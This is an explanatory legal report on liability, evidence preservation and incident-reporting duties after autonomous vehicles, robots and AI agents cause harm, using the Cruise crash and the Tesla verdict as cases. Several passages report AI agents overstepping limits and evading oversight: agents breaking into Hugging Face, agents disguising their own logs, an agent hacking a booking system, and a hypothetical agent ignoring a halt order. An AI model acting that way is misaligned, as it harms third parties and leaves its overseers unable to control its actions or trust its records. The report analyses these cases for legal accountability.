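At about half past nine that evening, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco who had stepped onto a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her and stopped. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath. It travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h), and she was still under it when it stopped again.

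The Nissan driver fled. The police considered that driver most at fault, though they also cited the pedestrian for a traffic violation. These details come from a law firm's investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). According to the report, the Cruise car moved a second time because its software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which the car was programmed to get out of traffic. That is a reasonable response to a scraped door, but with a person under the car the only safe choice was to stay put.

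The DMV's order states only that the second movement "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". A court would have needed medical evidence to find that it did cause further injury, because the Nissan's impact, the Cruise car's first impact and the dragging all happened within moments of each other.

### What Cruise told the authorities

At first, Cruise's staff concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed their car and left out the Nissan. Shortly after midnight they drafted a statement for journalists saying the car had stopped immediately after the impact. According to the investigation report, the drafters didn't yet know this was wrong. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer described the dragging in the company's internal chat, and by the time the meetings with officials began at 10:05, more than 100 employees had been told.

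Cruise's representatives nevertheless didn't mention it. They planned to play a 45-second video and let it speak for itself, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The authorities therefore learned different things at different times:

| Authority | What it got from Cruise on 3 October | When it got the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA | A spoken summary and a written report, both without the dragging, and a copy of the full video | Recall report on 2 November and corrected crash report on 3 November, both describing the dragging |
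| California DMV | No mention of the second movement | Full video on 13 October |
| CPUC | A telephone call that left out the dragging | Full video on 19 October, with a written answer that mentioned pulling over but not the dragging |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | The full video, played several times, and answers to their questions | Had it already |

NHTSA's *Consent Order* confirms the dates of the crash reports. Reports to the agency must describe what happens before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first report and its 11 October follow-up both left out the dragging.

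The DMV and Cruise disagree about how much of the video Cruise showed the department. According to the suspension order, the footage ended when the car first stopped. The law firm concluded that Cruise had played the full version, or tried to, but a forensic search couldn't establish which file was used. The investigators interviewed only Cruise's side. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions.

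The firm found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead the regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The finding and the charge are hard to reconcile. NHTSA had the full video within hours, which weighs against an intent to conceal. But the written form asked for post-crash details, which the company knew by then.

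### What it cost Cruise

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public service and driverless testing on 24 October 2023, with California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) adding that a suspension has no set length. The order gave two grounds, the car's behaviour and the failure to disclose it. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 driving systems. The payments came later:

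| Payment | Amount | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settlement with the pedestrian | $8–12 million, from an unnamed source | By May 2024 |
| Penalty to the CPUC | $112,500 | June 2024 |
| Civil penalty to NHTSA | $1.5 million | September 2024 |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 | November 2024 |

The settlement amount is the least certain figure. *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian* (Mathews, 2024) attributes it to someone with knowledge of the matter, and no official document confirms it.

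Cruise first offered to pay a state penalty of $75,000. The CPUC then issued a ruling asking why Cruise shouldn't pay $112,500, the daily fine of $7,500 for the 15 days in which the commission lacked the full details. Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise paid the $112,500, which was the maximum. CPUC's *Monthly Activity Report* (2024) confirms that the commission accepted a modified settlement on 20 June but does not give the amount.

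NHTSA's order also required two years of regular reports and meetings from Cruise. The criminal fine came with a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its promises, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

The three penalties add up to $2,112,500, about a quarter of the lowest estimate of the settlement. All three were for what Cruise had failed to tell officials. The only money paid for the dragging went to the woman, through a private agreement that left no public finding on who was liable for which injury.

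Losing permission to operate cost far more than the fines. GM cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion in the following six months. On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi work, citing the time and money needed to expand and a more competitive market. It didn't mention the accident. The reasons it gave are credible, because Cruise had lost $9.2 billion before tax since GM bought it in 2016. But the accident had kept Cruise's driverless cars off the road while its competitors expanded, so it probably hastened GM's decision.

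### Paying for the dragging

If the case had gone to trial, the woman's lawyers could have brought claims for negligence and product liability. To prove negligence, she would have had to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable person or company would have been, and that this caused her injury. Product liability covers harm caused by defective products. It is often called strict because the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. But for a faulty design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the defendant was careless.

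Both claims would have been weak for the first impact, since the car had almost no time to avoid someone thrown in front of it, but strong for the dragging. Cruise soon wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary, which shows that an alternative design was available.

Cruise couldn't have avoided liability by arguing that the Nissan's driver caused the first collision. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements, which are summaries of US law that courts often follow though they aren't statutes. Under its Restatement on physical harm, someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk must take reasonable care to limit the harm, even if the conduct was innocent. For example, a driver who runs someone over without being at fault must still take reasonable care not to drive off with the person under the car.

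Some invented figures show how a Californian court might have divided the damages. A jury puts the woman's medical costs and lost earnings at $3 million and her pain and suffering at $6 million. It assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the Nissan driver, 30 per cent to Cruise and 10 per cent to her. If the Nissan driver is never found, Cruise owes all of the financial losses except her 10 per cent share, or $2.7 million. It owes only its own 30 per cent share of the pain and suffering, or $1.8 million. Cruise would therefore pay $4.5 million, half of the total damages.

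### Warnings, recalls and later repairs

The Restatement on product liability has two sections about what a seller does after a sale. Section 10 makes a seller liable for harm caused by its failure to warn if a reasonable seller would have warned, which requires four things:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people to warn, and can assume they don't know of the risk.
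- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The middle two conditions often protected makers of kettles and ladders, who did not know where their products were. A developer whose robots connect to its servers every day can message every owner by phone within an hour, so it has little excuse for not warning them of a known danger.

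Section 11 on recalls is much milder. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if it acts unreasonably after a government order specifically requires the recall or after it chooses to start one. A company that recalls its robots carelessly can therefore be worse off under this section than one that never starts. Defenders of the rule usually argue that retrieving products is expensive and that regulators can weigh the cost better than a jury. That was a good argument when cars had to be taken to garages for repair, but it is weaker when a developer can correct every machine overnight with a download. Courts could reasonably expect more of such a developer.

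Both sections are about products that someone has sold or distributed. Waymo keeps its cars and sells rides, so a child hit by one of the cars after the school-bus update would probably rely on ordinary negligence. Much as under those sections, the question would be whether Waymo, once it had undertaken to correct the fault, took reasonable care to check that the correction worked.

Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence makes that harder to prove. Under the rule, a claimant can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. She can use the repair for other purposes, such as rebutting a company's claim that no safer design was feasible. Lawmakers didn't want companies to leave a danger in place for fear that repairing it would count against them.

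California's rule against using later repairs as evidence covers negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court refused to extend it to strict product liability. The court reasoned that a mass manufacturer wouldn't risk countless further injuries just to keep one repair out of evidence. Cruise's update might therefore have been admissible to prove a defect in a San Francisco state court but not in the federal court there. That reasoning fits robot fleets well, since a developer that leaves hundreds of machines uncorrected can expect more accidents and, after the first one, would struggle to claim it didn't know of the danger.

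### Harm to rescuers

A passer-by who crawls under a robot to free a cyclist may get hurt if it moves. American courts have long held that whoever carelessly caused the danger is liable to the rescuer as well as the cyclist. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in a 1921 New York case that "danger invites rescue", so the wrongdoer should expect somebody to try. If the rescue makes the cyclist's injury worse, the wrongdoer usually has to pay for that too, as long as the harm comes from an ordinary risk of helping.

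Firefighters and police officers have weaker claims. In many states they can't sue over the carelessness that brought them to the scene, because facing such dangers is their job. But California makes an exception for careless acts by someone who knows, or should know, that the responders are there. Suppose an operator's employee tells a fire crew that a robotaxi is immobilised, then clicks on the wrong car, and the robotaxi rolls over a firefighter's foot. The employee knew the crew was there, so the firefighter can sue the operator. This gives operators a strong reason to confirm with the crew that the car is off before anyone reaches under it.

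### The new European rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the directive is likely to make claims over defective commercial AI software easier.

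Software is now explicitly a product, whether it comes inside a robot or over the internet. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

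The biggest change for incident response concerns what happens after the sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software or updates under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If a developer learns in March that its robots grip too hard and hasn't corrected them by June, it can be liable when one breaks someone's arm that month, even if the robots met every expectation when they left the factory. The developer would normally not be liable if it had sent the correction and the owner had refused to install it.

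The Directive also makes evidence easier to get. Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Courts must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company doesn't disclose the evidence it should.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of harm.
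- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

A court must also presume that a defect existed, or that it caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely and the technical complexity of the case makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

If the Cruise accident happened in Lyon with a car covered by the Directive, the woman could ask for the full video and the log. A company that handed over footage ending at the first stop would risk a presumption that its car was defective. She might not need that, because a car that sets off again with a person underneath comes close to an obvious malfunction. The court would also have to consider the recall, since the Directive lists recalls among the circumstances that bear on whether a product is defective. This is nearly the opposite of Rule 407 and could make a company hesitate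 before a recall, but the rule on missing updates gives it a stronger reason to act, because doing nothing is no longer a defence.

The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, and only against manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. A claim against an operator that merely ran the robot badly falls under national law.

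A second law would have filled part of this gap. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Fault claims therefore still depend on the national rules of the 27 member states.

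### Britain's insurer pays first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place, its insurer must compensate the victim, who doesn't have to prove a defect or carelessness. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the developer.

The Act covers accidents that the vehicle only partly caused. If the San Francisco accident had happened in Britain, the woman could therefore have claimed from the Cruise car's insurer without first settling how much of her injury the Nissan caused. The insurer could have reduced the payment because she crossed against the light, and it would have had to look for the other driver. This arrangement suits harm done during a response particularly well, because the victim is usually the person least able to find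 out which command went to which machine.

The rule covers only vehicles that Britain officially recognises as self-driving, so it wouldn't help someone hurt by a humanoid robot at a trade fair. It may also keep the public from learning what went wrong if the insurer and the developer settle their dispute privately.

### A robot on the tram tracks

A driverless delivery van, insured for the road, is crossing a tram line when a pedestrian steps out in front of it. The van doesn't react. Somebody at a distance sends a stop command, and the van halts a metre short of her with its rear wheels on the rails. A tram hits it, and a passenger standing in the tram falls and breaks his wrist. Who pays him depends on the rule and on who stopped the van:

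| Who stopped it | Negligence | EU Directive | Britain's insurer rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | The operator, if its employee acted carelessly | The developer, if the van was defective | The van's insurer |
| Police | The police, if the order was careless and they have no immunity | The developer, if the van was defective | The van's insurer |
| Network company | The network company, if it should have known that a cut would strand the van | Probably the developer | The van's insurer |
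| Intruder | The intruder, or whoever left the van badly protected | The developer, if a security flaw made the van defective | Probably the van's insurer |

Suppose the operator's employee gave the order when the tram was six seconds away. Courts judge people in a sudden emergency by what a reasonable person would do with so little time, and stopping for a pedestrian is hard to fault. The passenger would probably get nothing for the stop itself. If the tram had been a minute away, he would have a good claim that the employee responded too late, because there was time to move the van or call the tram company.

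An operator that obeys a police order has a strong argument that it acted reasonably. The police may be liable instead, depending on the country. American officials often have immunity for judgement calls, but the UK Supreme Court decided in 2018 that West Yorkshire Police had to compensate an elderly passer-by whom officers knocked over during an arrest. Under the EU Directive, the police's part in the accident wouldn't reduce what the developer of a defective van owes the passenger.

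The network company's case is different because it sent no stop command. It blocked the van's SIM card after a caller reported a dangerous robot, and the van stopped because it had lost its signal. The company couldn't see the rails and may not have known that the card belonged to a vehicle, so a negligence claim against it would be weak. A claim against the developer would be stronger. Under the Directive's preamble, manufacturers aren't liable for faults in internet access, but a product that fails to stay safe without a connection can be defective. Vans lose their signal often enough that one built for a city with trams should clear the rails before it stops.

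The intruder may have meant well, perhaps as a security researcher who was already inside the system and saw the pedestrian. That might excuse stopping the van, but not breaking into its system. He may be impossible to find or have no money, so the passenger would claim against the company whose flaw let him in. The Directive helps here too, since a manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming the person who exploited the flaw. Britain's rule is less certain. If the intruder only triggered the van's own stop function, the van was arguably still driving itself, but if he was steering it, the insurer could object that it wasn't.

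It seems unfair for the passenger to get nothing just because everyone behaved sensibly. A Minnesota court faced a similar problem in 1910, in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation*. A crew kept their ship tied to someone else's dock during a storm, and the waves drove the ship against it. The court agreed that staying was the right decision but made the shipowner pay for the damage, because he had saved his ship at the dock owner's expense. The van's operator also benefited from the stop, which avoided a much larger claim from the pedestrian. The case was about property, so the passenger couldn't rely on it directly for a broken wrist, but its reasoning supports the British approach, in which he gets paid even if the stop was the right decision.

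### When an agent damages another company

Britain's rule works because every car on the road must be insured. No comparable requirement covers software agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although nobody at OpenAI had intended it.

Criminal law is hard to apply without intent. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, examines Britain's Computer Misuse Act. The Act's basic offence requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised. Another offence includes "causing an act to be done", which might cover the use of an agent, but prosecutors would still need to show that a person had the required knowledge or recklessness.

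HSF Kramer considers civil claims easier because courts can apply duty, breach and causation to the people who deployed the agent, designed the test and chose the safeguards. One way to measure breach comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. In deciding whether the barge's owner was at fault, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the size of the potential loss multiplied by its probability.

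Suppose that pausing a hacking test for a day costs $50,000 and a break-in at another company would cost that company $3 million. By Hand's formula, the developer should pause if the chance of a break-in is above about 1.7 per cent. A developer could argue that the chance was lower before any agent had misbehaved. That argument is very hard to sustain after an alert that agents are scanning the wrong network. OpenAI's alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, so any negligence claim would centre on it. The slow shutdown on 19 July would matter much less to Hugging Face, because the attack on it had already ended.

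Hugging Face would then have to show that the law compensates the kind of loss it suffered. American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses caused by negligence. In 2019 California's supreme court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income because of a nearby gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face could reply that intruders had altered its servers and that rebuilding them was a repair. That argument is reasonable, but the hours its staff spent replacing passwords look more like a purely financial loss.

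Companies can't claim under the new EU Directive. A hacked company's users could claim under it if their personal files were destroyed, but not if they were only leaked. For a leak, they might have a claim under data protection law, possibly against the hacked company. As HSF Kramer points out, the victim of an attack is still responsible for its own security, whoever or whatever the attacker was.

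A rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs might solve the problem of intent. If an employee breaks into a competitor's computers in the course of the job, the employer can be liable without having known about it. HSF Kramer describes the rule's extension to AI agents as untested. A developer resembles an employer in that it assigns the agent's work and profits from it. But the rule normally requires an employee who has committed a wrong, and an agent isn't a legal person and can't commit one. A court would therefore have to create a new rule rather than extend this one.

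Strict liability would avoid the question of fault. One argument for it is that a developer that switches off safeguards for a hacking test chooses to expose strangers' servers to a risk their owners had no say in. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Negligence is probably enough for an incident with several ignored warnings. Strict liability would matter more where an agent does damage without any earlier sign, because under negligence a careful developer would owe nothing and the victim would bear the whole loss.

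Fault may be easier to prove than it seems. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. A court could similarly infer fault when an agent is found inside a stranger's server, but only if the victim knows whose agent it is. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* stresses that Hugging Face couldn't tell which model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. A developer that stayed silent might never face a claim, so the law should treat concealment much more harshly than the accident, as the authorities did with Cruise.

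Several companies may share liability for one incident. BTO's *When AI goes rogue*, from a British law firm, notes that an incident can involve a model, an agent built on it, cloud servers, other firms' platforms and a customer's own code. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else, though the user hadn't asked for a break-in. The developer didn't choose the gym, but it should probably bear most of the cost because it could have trained or restricted the agent not to break into systems, while an ordinary user could hardly foresee that it would. A user who ignored a warning, or told the agent to get in by any means, would deserve a larger share.

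Companies can settle some questions of liability beforehand. HSF Kramer advises companies that deploy agents to check whether their contracts and insurance cover damage to outsiders, and Vorys, an American law firm, warns of possible gaps in cyber, professional and directors' policies. A contract may also help the victim. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and if the terms of service forbade unauthorised access, Hugging Face might claim for breach of contract without proving carelessness, which a company with no such contract couldn't do.

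More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, so public authorities may act even if Hugging Face never sues. That does little to help the owner of a small web forum who spent ten hours deleting an agent's posts. At $50 an hour, her loss is $500, which is less than a lawyer would cost. When developers notify people in her position, they could offer a fixed payment without requiring proof of fault. Paying 100 victims $500 each would cost $50,000.

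## Records, incident reports and investigations

A developer that offers $500 to everyone whose website its agents damaged has to know which websites they damaged. Courts, insurers and regulators need to know much more, and they usually have to rely on records that someone made or saved in the first hours of the incident, while other people were trying to end it.

### The log, the response record and the report

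A well-run response leaves three records, which people often confuse:

| Record | Who makes it | What a stranger needs from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | The machine, automatically | What it sensed, how it interpreted that, what it did, which commands it received, its software version, and the time of each entry |
| Response record | The operator's staff | Who noticed what and when, what they believed, who ordered which action, what they told the ambulance crew, what they changed afterwards |
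| Report | The developer or operator, for an authority | Which system, where and when, who got hurt, what the company doesn't know yet, and who holds the other two records |

If an employee remotely reversed the delivery robot that stopped on a cyclist's ankle, the log would show the command and the movement. Only the response record could establish that the employee thought the robot was stuck on a kerb. The report to the authority is usually a summary, often written when the company knows least about the incident.

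An outside investigator has to put all the records on one timeline. Suppose a robot's clock is 90 seconds slow. According to its log, the robot reversed at 17:42:40, and according to the telephone company, a dispatcher told the operator about the injured cyclist at 17:43:30. The operator seems to have reversed the robot before the call. But the robot actually reversed at 17:44:10, 40 seconds after the warning, which is a much worse mistake. Staff can prevent this confusion by photographing the robot's clock next to a phone that shows the correct time.

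For an agent, the log should also contain its instructions, every command it gave to its tools, and the model's exact version and settings. Even then, an investigator who reruns the model may get different behaviour, because most models generate text partly at random. Investigators also need to check the log against the network's record, because some of OpenAI's agents had disguised their own records.

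### How a response destroys evidence

People usually destroy evidence while doing something sensible:

- Restarting a frozen machine clears its working memory, which may hold the last seconds of sensor data, or the programs and keys an agent was using.
- A machine that keeps recording overwrites its oldest data. A robot that records 1.5 gigabytes a minute on a 500-gigabyte disk has about five and a half hours. After an accident at 17:40, it would lose the accident shortly after 23:00, even if it spent the evening parked in a depot with its cameras on.
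- An update replaces the software that made the mistake.
- Deleting an intruder's account may also delete the list of what the intruder did with it.

The following order avoids most of these losses:

1. Help the injured and make the scene safe, and note the time of anything that moves or changes the machine.
2. Disconnect the machine without switching it off, as soon as nobody needs the link, and pause its recording. This preserves the working memory and keeps updates out.
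3. Copy the working memory, then the disk. Calculate a checksum for each copy, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
4. Save what is stored elsewhere, such as remote commands, telephone recordings, maps and the old software, and turn off automatic deletion.
5. Disable accounts and cancel keys, but delete nothing.
6. Tell the authority what is about to change, then repair and restart.

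If an agent is still using stolen keys, responders have to cancel them first. A fleet can return to work before the investigation ends. For example, a delivery company could set aside a robot that hit a cyclist and update the other sixty overnight, so that a care home would still get its breakfast delivery.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, on serious incidents, contains a rule about step 6. Under the amended text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider must investigate without delay and take corrective action. But it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. On a literal reading, this restriction covers only investigations, so it might not apply to an urgent safety fix that wipes the same evidence. Because informing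 the authority takes one email, a provider would be unwise to rely on that reading.

Under a more general rule in American courts, anyone who can reasonably expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant data. If a company loses electronic data that it should have kept, the court can order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the data, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the data was unfavourable to the company.

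### A claim that comes eight months later

An injured person may need months to recover, find a lawyer and work out whom to sue. Many of the rules on keeping data assume that she will be quicker:

| Rule | What has to be kept | For how long | Still there after eight months? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least six months | Perhaps not |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Data on the safety decisions of machines with self-evolving behaviour | One year | Yes, but for authorities |
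| UN Regulation 157, for cars that drive themselves within a lane | Times at which the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or made an emergency manoeuvre | Until newer entries overwrite it | Depends on how much the car has driven |
| German Road Traffic Act, for cars that can hand control back to a driver | Time and position of each handover | Six months, or three years after an accident | Yes |
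| California Vehicle Code | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | Three years | Yes |

The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The July 2026 amendments excluded most robots from the Act's detailed duties by adding the Machinery Regulation to a list of product laws that already included vehicle-approval law. A system that controls traffic lights is therefore a better test of the log requirement than a robot or a vehicle.

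Suppose a city installs such a system in January 2028, and that month it shows green in two directions at once. A driver breaks her hip in the resulting crash and sues in September. The Act's six-month minimum would have allowed the city to delete the log in July, and data protection law gives the city a reason not to keep personal data longer than necessary. The driver could argue that six months is too short for a system that can cause injuries, because the Act also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose". She would probably be right, but that would not recover a deleted log. It would have been far more useful for a lawyer to write to the city in the first week and ask it to keep the log.

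The German and Californian rules handle this better because an accident triggers a longer retention period, but they fail when nobody notices the accident. If a delivery robot clips someone's heel and drives on, the operator may not learn of it until the person files a claim.

Another gap in California's minimum is that it covers only the 30 seconds before a collision, while the worst part of the Cruise accident came afterwards, when the car dragged the woman. An ordinary event data recorder, which new cars in Europe must have, would not fill this gap, because it typically saves about five seconds before a crash and may not trigger at all when a car rolls over someone at walking pace. A better rule would be to keep the data from a minute before any contact to a minute after it for as long as the injured person can sue, which would cost very little.

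### Who has to be told, and by when

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover "frontier" models, the largest general-purpose models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The American crash order covers driverless cars and cars with driver assistance.

| Rule | Who must be told | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
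| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | The authority of the country where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applies since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
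| New York RAISE Act | The state | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025 and later amended; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US crash order | NHTSA | 5 days for severe crashes; the 15th of the next month for others | In force in its third amended version since 16 June 2025 |

On the most natural reading, the European duty to report under Article 73 exists, but nobody yet has anything to report. The amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, but not Article 73. Many companies would also have had trouble finding the right office, because only nine of the 27 member states had fully named their authorities in June 2026, according to Forkast. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, it generally reports to the Commission's AI Office instead, which passes the report on.

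Once the duty takes effect, a provider's deadline for reporting an incident may start before the provider has heard of it. The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If they run from the deployer's awareness and the deployer waits eleven days to tell the provider, the provider has four days left. The Act tells deployers to inform the provider immediately, so providers should give them a staffed phone number.

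Article 55 already separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice for such models sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days. OpenAI filed a report about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but lawyers disagree on whether it had to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it did, whereas Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The main model was an unreleased prototype, which supports Hennis's view. But the tests involved several models, so the answer may depend on whether one that was already on the market took part. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission questioned both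 OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

SB 53 would probably not have required a report on the break-in. It requires developers to report loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of connected products, including many robots, to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already using, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The first warning is due within 24 hours.

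### One crash, several deadlines

At 9 a.m. on Tuesday 8 December 2026, a driverless delivery van in Sacramento hits a cyclist. An agent built on the company's own frontier model plans the vans' routes. The cyclist dies in hospital on Thursday. At 3 p.m. that day, engineers establish that before the crash the agent had ignored an employee's order to halt.

| Rule | When the time starts | Report due |
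| --- | --- | --- |
| US crash order | Tuesday, with the first news of the crash | Sunday 13 December; an update about the death by 15 January |
| SB 53, ordinary report | Thursday, 15:00 | Friday 25 December |
| SB 53, if other vans still follow the agent | Thursday, 15:00 | Friday 11 December, 15:00 |
| RAISE Act | Thursday, 15:00 | Would be Sunday 13 December, 15:00, but the law isn't in force yet |
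| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Doesn't start | None, because the crash happened outside the EU |

If the crash had happened in Lyon, Article 73 still wouldn't apply, because it doesn't cover vehicles. The company might have to tell the AI Office about the model, and under the code of practice it would have ten days to do so for a death. If the agent had been controlling traffic lights in Lyon in 2028, Article 73's ten-day limit would apply.

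NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) moves weekend deadlines to the next working day, except for five-day reports, which can fall due on a Sunday. The reporting period starts when a company has "notice" of a crash, meaning it has received facts or allegations from any source, including a newspaper or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified them. Under SB 53 the period starts when the company discovers the incident, so a company that investigates slowly gets longer to report. NHTSA's rule is better on this point because it removes that advantage.

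Early reports will contain gaps, and both NHTSA's order and Article 73 accept an incomplete first report followed by a fuller one. A company can write "unknown" where it lacks information, but it must still report what its staff know. Cruise was penalized for leaving out details its staff knew.

### Events outside the crash order

NHTSA's order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. The three Waymo cars that drove into a construction closure in November 2026 didn't hit anything, so the order didn't require a report. It also doesn't require one when a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, or blocks an ambulance. The regulator learned about the school bus incidents from the news.

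Some commenters also asked for reports of near misses. NHTSA declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) because this would burden the industry, though it plans a formal rule to make the order permanent. It estimates that current reporting takes all companies together 19,208 hours a year, roughly the work of ten full-time employees. Reporting every instance of hard braking would multiply that many times over for little benefit. But a monthly count of closed lanes entered, school buses passed and emergency vehicles blocked would take little extra work for companies whose cars already record these events.

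The order runs for three years from April 2025, but it also needs approval from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The last approval dated from March 2023 and lasted three years, and NHTSA was still asking for a new one in May 2026. Nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number, so a company that failed to file a report between the two approvals might try to use the gap as a defence.

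Even with approval, the penalties are modest for large companies. They reach $27,874 a day for each violation, so a report ten days late could cost $278,740. The maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million, and a single report would have to be more than 13 years late to reach that.

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, criticises the order for missing crashes that involve driver-assistance systems. Since the last amendment, manufacturers no longer have to report crashes of cars with these systems if the only result is a tow-away. They often don't hear of crashes anyway, because private owners may not tell them.

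### The Benavides verdict

A lawsuit over a Tesla crash shows that missing data can have serious consequences. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

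The car sent Tesla a record of the crash within minutes, but Tesla maintained for years that it didn't have the data. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered traces from the car's computer showing that Tesla had received the upload. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing evidence, and Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists awards of $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two awards are Tesla's 33 per cent share of about $129 million in compensatory damages.

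The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers, and the $200 million doesn't show how much weight jurors gave to that argument or to the missing data. Still, the dispute over the data must have made it harder for Tesla to win the jury's trust. Tesla had also turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026), so going to trial has so far cost it about $183 million more than settling would have.

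The data could have helped Tesla. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and the company's main defence was that he had overridden the system. A defendant looks more credible if it produces such evidence in the first month than if it waits until the other side has found it. The plaintiffs had to pay an expert to get a file that Tesla already had.

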